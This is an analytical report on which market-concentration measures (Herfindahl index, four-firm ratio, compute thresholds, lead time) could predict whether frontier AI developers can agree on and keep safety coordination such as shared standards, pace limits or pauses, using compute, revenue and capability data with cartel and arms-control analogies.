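# Which Measures of Market Concentration Predict Whether Frontier AI Developers Can Coordinate

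## What would a concentration measure have to predict?

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of an activity. Competition authorities measure it partly because a few rivals can coordinate more easily than many. The International Competition Network's *Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis Coordinated Effects* (2025), guidance from a network of these authorities, lists two changes that can make coordination more likely: a fall in the number of significant players, and the loss of a maverick, a firm with unusually strong reasons to compete rather than go along with its rivals. Authorities treat coordination as a danger because it usually comes at customers' expense. But some people have begun to hope for it in artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most capable models may need to agree on safety rules or slow down together, as several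 of their leaders urged in 2026. A concentrated industry might find that easier. Whether concentration would help depends on how one measures it and what one expects the measure to predict.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Such training takes vast amounts of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), and the expense keeps the group small, but it is less clear which companies belong to it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) names Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,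 a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026. Only four companies appear on both lists. Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker, and neither list includes a Chinese company. The number of frontier developers therefore depends on who is counting, which is a problem if that number is used to measure concentration.

### Why a developer does not slow down alone

Suppose the head of one of these companies decides that the field is moving too fast and considers slowing down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a firm that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The delay also might not protect the firm, because a catastrophe that began with a rival's model would ruin the cautious firm too.

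Gan models this with three labs, each choosing how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole gain from arriving sooner and improves its odds of winning the market, but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. In the worked scenario, the labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists everywhere in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. All three labs would do better under the rule, but each would gain by breaking it. This structure matters more than the figures. Several inputs, including the 75 percent, come from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures are not a forecast.

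Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, used to imply that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how a February 2026 revision dropped that commitment. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic will now delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. This reasoning may be convenient for Anthropic. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that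 the company would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest condition to a promise it would not keep.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

Still, rivalry need not end in a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that a single disaster would put out of business. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, both hold back out of self-interest, without an agreement. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement can help most in this middle range because it can change those expectations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory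 game, where players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices and players tended to match their rival's choice from the previous round. However, the choices of people in a game are weak evidence for how companies with billions at stake would behave, and the game did not test the effect of concentration.

### Four kinds of agreement

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, separates what one company can do alone from what takes the whole industry. A company can let in outside evaluators on its own, but common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need its rivals' cooperation. Agreements among rivals also differ in how much they require of their members. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996), a study of treaties, defines the depth of an agreement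 as the extent to which its members must depart from what they would have done without it. Four kinds of agreement can be roughly ordered by depth.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination. Felstead's examples include telling rivals about safety incidents and near-misses, exchanging methods for keeping models under control, and testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. A participating developer gives up some secrecy and takes on some legal risk, but keeps its release dates.

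A shared standard is an agreement on how developers test, secure or audit their models that does not limit how fast each developer moves. The White House Accord, for example, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on pace. Members must commit staff and compute and accept some delay. How much this improves safety is open to dispute. When every lab in Gan's model must raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent.

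Under a pace limit, members accept a cap on how fast capabilities advance, which is what they compete on. The example now under discussion is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests setting it at 60 to 90 days at first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This estimate rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

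A pause stops a defined kind of development for a time. Felstead's version is an agreement to stop if a model crosses a set safety threshold. Even people who want to slow down disagree sharply about pauses. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international deal.

The kind of work a pause covers matters a great deal. Lifland's group also modelled a six-week delay to pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, with all other research continuing. This delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A narrow pause can thus require less of its members than a long waiting period, so an agreement's depth is a better guide than its name to how hard it will be to reach.

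### Reached, kept, effective

Whether developers can "coordinate" involves three questions: whether they can reach an agreement, whether its members will keep it, and whether the field as a whole would change much if every member complied fully.

Competition lawyers, who mostly want to prevent coordination, divide the problem in nearly the same way. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese*, have a chapter on coordination that deals separately with reaching terms, monitoring and deterring deviation, and disruption. *Competition Law in Tourism* traces the European test to a case about two tour operators, Airtours and First Choice. Under that test, firms can coordinate for long only if they can see whether the others comply, if cheating would be credibly punished, and if outsiders do not undo the result.

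Developers can agree on terms more easily when there are few of them and they want similar things. Whether they keep to those terms depends on what they can see and on what a cheat stands to gain. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until release, because a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival responds. A developer can also cheat more quietly, by not declaring that a model has passed a danger threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had a reason not to make this declaration under its old policy, because it would have triggered burdensome measures or even a pause. Several developers bound by a similar rule would each have the same reason.

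The effectiveness of an agreement depends largely on the developers that don't sign it. Suppose a field has three firms. Alder and Birch each own 40 percent of the compute, and Cedar owns the other 20. The usual measures of concentration are high and suggest that a deal would be easy, since the two leaders have similar models and only need to persuade each other. They agree to stop development for twelve months, and both comply. Cedar, which has not signed, is three months behind and continues at its usual speed. It catches up after three months and is nine months ahead of Alder and Birch when the pause ends. The pause has delayed the frontier by three months and given the lead to the one firm that didn't want to take part.

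Now leave every share as it was and put Cedar eighteen months behind. The same pause delays the frontier by the full twelve months, and the leaders restart with six months in hand. In general, if every member keeps a pause of *T* months and the outsiders' speed does not change, the frontier slips by

min(*T*, *L*) months,

where *L* is the lead time, the months by which the best member is ahead of the best outsider. The compute shares are identical in the two cases, so no measure built from shares alone can tell them apart. The leaders themselves can, of course, and if they see Cedar coming they may never sign. Anthropic has written that calculation into its policy: when it delays because it is ahead, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

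Parties can also keep an agreement without changing their behaviour, if it requires little of them. Downs and colleagues compare this to orchestras that lose three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes, perhaps because they switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a good record of compliance may only mean that governments avoid treaties they would break. In the paper's model of two countries with 100 percent tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Permanent retaliation, the harshest punishment in the model, can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. Deep agreements need strong enforcement, so the success of shallow ones is poor evidence that deep ones will last.

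### Predicting from a handful of cases

Nobody appears to have tested any concentration measure against the behaviour of frontier AI developers, and there are few cases to test one on. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025. By early 2026 Anthropic and eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks, but each adopted its own, and similar policies do not amount to an agreement. The accord and the other attempts of 2026 followed. Economists can compare many industries to learn whether concentrated ones fix prices more often, but no such comparison exists for AI, and none will for years.

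"Predict" must then mean something weaker. A measure deserves some trust if theory explains why a change in it should alter what developers do, if it has separated successes from failures in fields with longer records, and if the recent AI episode turned out as it indicated. Even this weaker test is easy to misapply, because most measures agree most of the time. A field of four equal firms looks concentrated whether one counts the firms, adds up the shares of the largest, or uses the Herfindahl index, which gives large firms extra weight. If those four firms strike a deal, it supports all three measures equally. Cases in which measures disagree are more informative, as with compute shares and lead time in the story of Cedar. The orchestra's problem also applies here, because developers rarely propose agreements that they expect to fail, so the failures that would expose a bad measure tend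 to go unrecorded. And with so few cases, anyone can find a measure that fits them afterwards.

The evidence consists of theory, that one episode, and analogies with three older kinds of agreement. Cartels, which are groups of firms that hold output down or prices up, come first because their members face such similar incentives. Each member gives up something it wants on condition that the others do too, and each could gain by secretly cheating. The resemblance is close enough to cause legal trouble, and Felstead puts output restrictions first among the antitrust concerns that collaboration between labs might raise. But a cartel can often punish a cheat by cutting prices and taking the customers back, whereas a developer that cheats on a pause may gain a lead that the others can't close.

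The closest parallel to a shared standard among AI developers is a standards body, where competing firms write common technical rules. Standards bodies show rivals agreeing openly, usually for years, but they may not show whether firms will comply when compliance costs them money. A manufacturer that ignores a common plug or file format tends to lose customers, so it has its own reason to conform, whereas a developer that skimps on safety tests may lose none.

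Arms control is the closest analogy to an international pause or limit on the pace of AI development. Countries agree to limit weapons that each would like to have, with no higher authority to enforce the agreement, and an American and a Chinese developer would be in much the same position. Lifland thinks the international case cannot be avoided, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down and the American lead over China is much shorter. The analogy is weakest on verification, because inspectors can count missiles, but a developer's best model may sit unreleased on its own servers. This is why Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company.

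## How is concentration measured, and what are the figures for frontier AI?

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms, but this counts a very large firm and a start-up equally, so economists usually use market shares. The four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) is the combined share of the four largest firms. It is 80 percent whether those firms have 35, 25, 15 and 5 percent or 20 percent each, so it doesn't show how evenly the four divide the market. It also leaves out all other firms.

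The Herfindahl index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a thousand equal firms score 10. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so a firm with 30 percent of the market adds 900 points, while three firms with 10 percent each add 300 in total. A firm with 1 percent adds a single point, so gaps in the data on small firms have little effect on the index.

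The HHI is easier to interpret when converted to a numbers equivalent, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The conversion divides 10,000 by the index, so an HHI of 2,200 corresponds to about four and a half equal-sized firms.

### Fewness and inequality in one number

The HHI rises for two different reasons, and a little algebra separates them. Write the shares as fractions *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, for *n* firms. The shares sum to 1, so the average share is 1/*n*. The variance *V*, which measures how unequal the firms are, is the average squared distance from that average:

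*V* = (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − 1/*n*)² = (1/*n*) Σ*sᵢ*² − 1/*n*²

Multiplying through by *n* and rearranging gives

Σ*sᵢ*² = 1/*n* + *nV*.

The left side is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying it by 10,000 converts it to the usual scale. The first term on the right depends only on the number of firms. The second depends on how unequal their sizes are, and it is zero when all firms are the same size.

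In a market of five firms with 20 percent each, the variance of the shares is zero, so the HHI is 10,000/5 = 2,000. If one firm instead has 60 percent and the other four have 10 percent each, the first term is still 2,000 because there are still five firms. The large firm is 0.4 above the average share and each small one is 0.1 below it, so the variance is (0.16 + 4 × 0.01)/5 = 0.04. The second term is therefore 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, or 2,000 points. The HHI doubles to 4,000, and the numbers equivalent falls from 5 to 2.5.

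The HHI rises both when there are fewer firms and when their market shares are more unequal. These may have opposite effects on coordination, which complicates using the index to forecast an agreement. Having fewer firms should help, because there are fewer parties to persuade and watch. Inequality may hinder agreement, because a firm with 60 percent of the market and firms with 10 percent are likely to want different terms, and a small firm has more to gain by cheating.

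Markets with almost the same HHI can also have very different structures. A market with one firm at 40 percent, four at 10 percent each and twenty at 1 percent each has an HHI of 2,020, while a market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000. An agreement covering every firm would need twenty-five signatures in the first market and five in the second.

### Counting the capable, and timing the gap

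Two further measures suit AI better than they suit most industries. One is the number of organisations whose compute exceeds some threshold. It is meant to identify compute-capable developers, which have enough computing power to train a frontier model, whether or not they have trained one or have any customers.

The threshold is hard to set because the frontier moves so fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, about 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A threshold of 500,000 would have excluded OpenAI at the end of 2024, but a year later OpenAI had more than three times that amount.

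The other measure is lead time, which decided the outcome in the story of Cedar. Unlike the HHI, which describes a market, lead time describes a proposed agreement, so the industry has no single lead time until the signatories are specified. If Anthropic signs alone, its lead is measured against OpenAI or Google. If all the American developers sign, their lead is measured against the best developer outside the agreement, and it is probably longer even though the models are the same.

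### What the merger thresholds are for

Competition authorities publish HHI thresholds for assessing mergers, which don't necessarily mark the point where coordination starts. The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either the market's HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30 percent of the market. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which is 2*ab*. For example, a firm with 10 percent that buys one with 5 percent adds exactly 100 points.

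The European Commission's 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors use HHI thresholds to exclude most mergers from closer review. The Commission is unlikely to find a problem if the HHI after the merger is below 1,000. Apart from listed exceptions, such as the purchase of a maverick, the same holds if the HHI is between 1,000 and 2,000 and the merger adds fewer than 250 points, or if it is above 2,000 and the merger adds fewer than 150. The Commission's April 2026 draft would replace these guidelines.

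Both sets of thresholds are rules of thumb for deciding which mergers deserve a closer look. They have some bearing on coordination, since the American guidelines count a highly concentrated market among the signs that rivals may coordinate. Between 2010 and 2023 the American agencies drew the line for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, so the market of five equal firms changed category when the line moved, even though its firms' shares stayed the same.

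Merger officials define a market by asking which products customers would switch to if the price rose. To judge whether AI developers could coordinate a pause, it is better to ask who else could train a dangerous model. A company that resells other developers' models may matter a great deal in a merger review but not at all to a pause.

### Who owns the computing power

The best data on concentration in AI cover chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the next four owners: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies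 together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the shares are roughly 25, 17.5, 12.5, 11 and 5 percent. The CR4 is 66 percent, and the squares of the five shares sum to about 1,240. Smaller owners hold the other 29 percent, including cloud companies such as CoreWeave, the Chinese companies (which together have just over 5 percent) and many enterprises and laboratories. None of them seems to be larger than Oracle, so they can add at most about 140 points. The HHI for ownership is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, which is equivalent to seven or eight firms of equal size and well below the American threshold.

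These figures rest on estimates because Nvidia does not publish its customers' purchases. Epoch AI reconstructs them from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, analysts' estimates of each customer's share, and the customers' own capital spending. Oracle's share is the least certain because few analysts have covered it. The interval for Google's custom chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which puts the sum for the five owners between about 1,130 and 1,300. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) also removed an error that had added around a million H100-equivalents to the world total. With that error, the sum for the five would be about 1,120. These uncertainties do not change the broad finding that the market is moderately concentrated.

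The list of owners omits OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important frontier developers, because Epoch AI attributes the chips a developer uses through a cloud company to that cloud company. An ownership index therefore measures concentration among the companies that own AI chips, while several of the developers that would have to agree with each other rent theirs.

### Who uses it

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develop frontier AI within Google and Meta, get only part of their parent companies' compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs recommendation systems that choose advertisements and videos. Third-party estimates suggested that Meta split its chips about evenly between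 frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's compute. DeepMind may therefore not be the largest user of compute, even though Google owns the most by a wide margin.

The estimates for the Chip Users explorer try to strip all this out and count only what each developer uses for research, training and running its models. At the end of 2025 the medians, in H100-equivalents with 90 percent intervals, were:

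- OpenAI: 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million)
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million)
- Anthropic: 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million)
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million)
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI: 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million)

If these five are the whole market, the CR4 is 90 percent and the HHI is about 2,220, which is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so unequal market shares add only about 220 points. By this measure, the leading developers are few and fairly evenly matched.

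Errors in the individual figures could put the HHI anywhere from about 2,060 to about 2,810. The low end uses the values within the intervals that make the five developers most alike. The high end makes them as unequal as the intervals allow, with DeepMind at its highest and the others at their lowest. Both combinations are unlikely, so the HHI is more reliable than the individual figures.

The individual figures need care. OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and a rival's estimate is not an ideal source. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch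 suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic grew late in the year or because its chips are cheaper. Setting Anthropic's compute at 42 percent of OpenAI's would raise the HHI to about 2,320.

The compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers could also be attributed to either company. OpenAI gains influence from this use but cannot redirect the chips to research. Epoch excludes this compute from OpenAI's total. Including it could increase that total by up to about 25 percent, which would raise the HHI by roughly 110 points.

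The threshold count is much less robust than the HHI. Five developers had more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and three had more than a million. Meta's median estimate was 996,000, but the interval runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million, so Meta could have been on either side of a million. Microsoft and Amazon could add two more developers to the count. Both own millions of chips and run laboratories that build large models, but Epoch does not know how much compute those laboratories have. If a compute-capable developer is one that could train a frontier model if it decided to, there seems to be little reason to exclude either company.

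All these figures describe the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else changed, that lease would raise the HHI from 2,220 to about 2,360 and take SpaceXAI below the 500,000 threshold, though SpaceXAI was also building a much larger site. Renting out computing capacity can therefore remove a developer from the count until the contract ends.

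Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Epoch estimated that the two companies together accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. As a naive illustration, it calculated that their share would double in two and a half years if their compute grew a third faster than the world's.

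### Who earns the money

Competition lawyers would usually start with revenue, which gives by far the highest concentration figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. If only these two companies are counted, their shares are 62 and 38 percent and the HHI is about 5,280.

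Most of that number comes from counting two firms. The HHI of a two-firm market cannot fall below 5,000, whatever the firms earn, so better data barely change it. For the third quarter of 2026, the Associated Press reported revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic, whose growth had slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI's revenue had risen by nearly half, to $10 billion. These figures give an HHI of about 5,340.

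Reported figures for OpenAI's revenue differ widely, but the choice between them barely changes the HHI. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that its annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The reports may be counting different things, although a quarter with $10 billion of revenue fits the lower figure better. Compared with Anthropic's July figure, $70 billion would make OpenAI the leader and $50 billion would leave it second. The HHI is about 5,010 with the higher figure and 5,080 with the lower.

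The HHI also doesn't show a change of leader over time. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $30 billion, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, giving an HHI of 5,800. By the summer Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, but the HHI had fallen by only about 500 points.

Differences in accounting cause a smaller distortion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic books all of that revenue as its own before passing a share back. In 2025 that share came to 8 percent of its revenue. OpenAI booked only a fifth of what Microsoft earned from products built on OpenAI models, and since April 2026 it has received nothing from Microsoft's sales of this kind. OpenAI's revenue therefore no longer reflects customers who use its models through Microsoft. Taking 8 percent off Anthropic's summer figure brings the HHI to about 5,200.

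Defining the market more broadly changes the answer much more. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. On that estimate, Anthropic has about a third of the market and OpenAI a fifth, and together they contribute about 1,460 points to the HHI. If no other firm is larger than OpenAI, the rest can add at most 856. The HHI is therefore between about 1,460 and 2,310, a range that includes the American threshold.

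### Capability and the gap to outsiders

A pause or a pace limit concerns capability, so capability would be the natural basis for a measure of concentration. Epoch publishes an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174, and the previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

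An HHI calculated from those scores is useless as a measure of concentration. The formula gives the two models "shares" of 50.7 and 49.3 percent and an index of 5,001, but capability isn't divided among companies the way sales are, since one company's score takes nothing from another's. The scale also has no natural zero, so shifting its starting point would change every share without changing any model. And because frontier models score so close together, the index is always about 10,000 divided by the number of models included, which makes it little more than a count of firms.

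The scores are more useful for estimating a lead in months. If the best member is *d* points ahead of the best outsider and the frontier rises by *g* points a year, the lead is 12*d*/*g* months. At 15 points a year, for example, a 5-point gap is a lead of four months. The scores are uncertain, so a lead of a few points may not be real. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

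An agreement among the leading American developers depends most on how far ahead they are of developers outside it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of June 1 put the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In May Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate and Moonshot's results can both be true because general benchmarks and hacking ability are different things, so the length of the lead also depends on which capability the agreement is meant to restrain.

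If closed developers lead by four months, a twelve-month pause that they all kept would delay the frontier by four months, or by the full twelve if their lead is at the top of Amodei's range. These estimates of the lead compare publicly available models, so they understate the lead of any developer with a stronger unreleased model.

### Where the market ends

Epoch's list of compute users covers only the largest developers based in the United States. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says this reflects how far the research had got, and that leading Chinese laboratories would in principle belong on the list. Chinese companies own around a million H100-equivalents. If all of these went to frontier AI, adding them would lower the HHI from 2,220 to about 1,840 with one company using them all, or to about 1,670 with six companies sharing them equally. Chinese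 companies certainly use some of these chips for other things, but the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power they rent abroad.

Adding Chinese firms changes revenue concentration much less. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Including them lowers the HHI from 5,280 for the two firms alone to about 4,400, still far above any threshold. The lead-time figures suggest that an agreement could not safely ignore these firms, despite their small share of revenue.

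The market can also be defined more broadly, to include everyone who uses AI chips for any purpose. The five American developers used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Measured against that total, their shares contribute only about 325 points to the index, down from 2,220. Much of the remaining compute goes to video generation, biology, robotics, advertising and smaller language-model companies. Most of these users could not train a frontier model, so this wider market is the wrong one for assessing a pause, though it is better for estimating how much spare compute an outsider could rent.

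The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that the number of developers at what it calls the "economic frontier" rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Chip ownership, meanwhile, became more concentrated, with the share of the five largest owners rising by eight percentage points in under two years. Both trends can occur together because more developers can reach the frontier while renting chips from fewer owners. A count of eight developers is also compatible with a wide range of HHI scores, from 1,250 if all eight are equal to nearly 10,000 if one does almost all the business.

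The table compares the measures. The ranges for compute used come from the 90 percent intervals, and the other ranges come from the different ways of dividing up what the data leave unassigned. A dash means that the measure does not apply on that basis or that no figure exists.

| Basis and date | CR4 | HHI | Numbers equivalent | Count | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned, whole world, end of 2025 | 66% | 1,240–1,380 | 7–8 | 5 owners above 1 million H100-equivalents | – |
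| Compute used, five US developers, end of 2025 | 90% | 2,220 (2,060–2,810) | 4.5 (3.6–4.9) | 5 above 500,000; 3 above 1 million | – |
| Compute used, the same five plus all Chinese-owned chips, end of 2025 | 77% | 1,670–1,840 | 5.4–6 | 3 or 4 above 1 million | – |
| Revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI only, summer 2026 | 100% | 5,280 | 1.9 | 2 | – |
| Revenue, whole generative AI market, summer 2026 | over 50% | 1,460–2,310 | 4–7 | – | – |
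| Capability of released models, 2026 | – | – | – | – | 4 months over open-weight models; 6–12 months over China in cyber capabilities |
| OECD "economic frontier" | – | – | – | 8, up from 2 three years earlier | – |

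## Why should the number of developers matter in theory?

Five companies can presumably agree more easily than twenty. Economists argue that each extra company makes it harder both to find terms that suit everyone and to keep to them. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, treat the first claim, about finding terms, as an intuition with little literature behind it. The second follows from some short algebra, which also helps to explain when the number of firms is a misleading guide to whether they can coordinate.

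### A cartel's arithmetic

Suppose *n* firms sell the same product, have the same costs and agree to charge the monopoly price. Together they earn *M* each period, so each earns *M*/*n*. Any firm can cheat by charging slightly less. That firm then wins every customer and earns all of *M* for one period, after which the others cut their prices to cost and no firm makes a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm cares about later profits. The discount factor, δ, measures this: a euro that arrives next period is worth δ euros today. A firm that keeps the agreement earns

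(*M*/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)),

while a firm that cheats earns *M* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) is at least *M*, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The profit *M* cancels out, so the size of the market makes no difference. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. The threshold rises with the number of firms because each firm's share of the profit shrinks, while a firm that cheats still takes all of it.

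Ivaldi and colleagues also express the condition as an interest rate. Two firms can sustain the agreement if the rate is at most 100 percent per period, three if it is at most 50 percent, and five if it is at most 25 percent. Companies that check each other's prices every month face much lower rates per period, so on this arithmetic alone even ten firms would have little trouble. The condition becomes much harder to meet once its assumptions are relaxed.

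### Unequal members

A firm with a share *s* of the profit earns *sM* per period by staying loyal but can take all of *M* by cheating, so the same algebra gives δ ≥ 1 − *s*. An agreement lasts only if every member meets its own condition, which is strictest for the smallest member.

The Herfindahl index (HHI) can therefore mislead about how easily firms can collude. Of the two five-firm markets compared earlier, the one with equal firms has an HHI of 2,000 and needs a discount factor of 0.8. The one with a giant firm and four firms of 10 percent has an HHI of 4,000 and needs 0.9. An agreement is harder to keep in the second market, even though the index rates it as twice as concentrated. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make the same point more generally, noting that more concentrated industries may be less symmetric and therefore less prone to collusion.

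SpaceXAI used about 10 percent of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. If the benefits of an agreement followed compute, the five would need a discount factor of 0.9, the same as the market with an HHI of 4,000, although their own HHI is only about 2,220. SpaceXAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic would cut its share to about 5 percent and raise the required discount factor to 0.95. The lease also raises the HHI, so anyone who took a higher HHI to mean easier coordination would conclude that the lease had helped.

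Ivaldi and colleagues warn against relying on market shares, because firms can change them. The larger members could offer the smallest one a bigger share, and evening out all five shares would bring the threshold back down to 0.8. The reasons the shares differ matter more. A firm with lower costs or a better product has less to fear from a price war, so the others may have to give it more than an equal share to keep it loyal.

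When firms differ in production capacity, the largest can be the hardest to hold to an agreement, because it has the most spare capacity with which to cheat and the small firms can do little to punish it. If the other firms together cannot serve the whole market, the threshold is the largest firm's share of total capacity, which is 0.6 when one firm has 60 percent and 0.2 when five firms have equal shares. Compute is a kind of capacity, so the developer hardest to hold to an AI agreement could be either the smallest or the largest. In both versions, equal firms can sustain an agreement more easily than unequal ones, contrary to what the HHI would predict.

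### Slow detection and sudden upheaval

The basic game assumes that firms notice cheating after one period. If they take *T* periods to notice and respond, the cheat keeps the whole profit for that long, and the threshold rises to

δ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*T*).

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this for two firms, and the result extends directly to *n* firms. Two firms that take three periods to detect cheating need a discount factor of at least 0.79 to sustain collusion, almost the same as the 0.80 needed by five firms that detect it after one period. Slow detection can therefore cancel out most of the advantage of having few firms.

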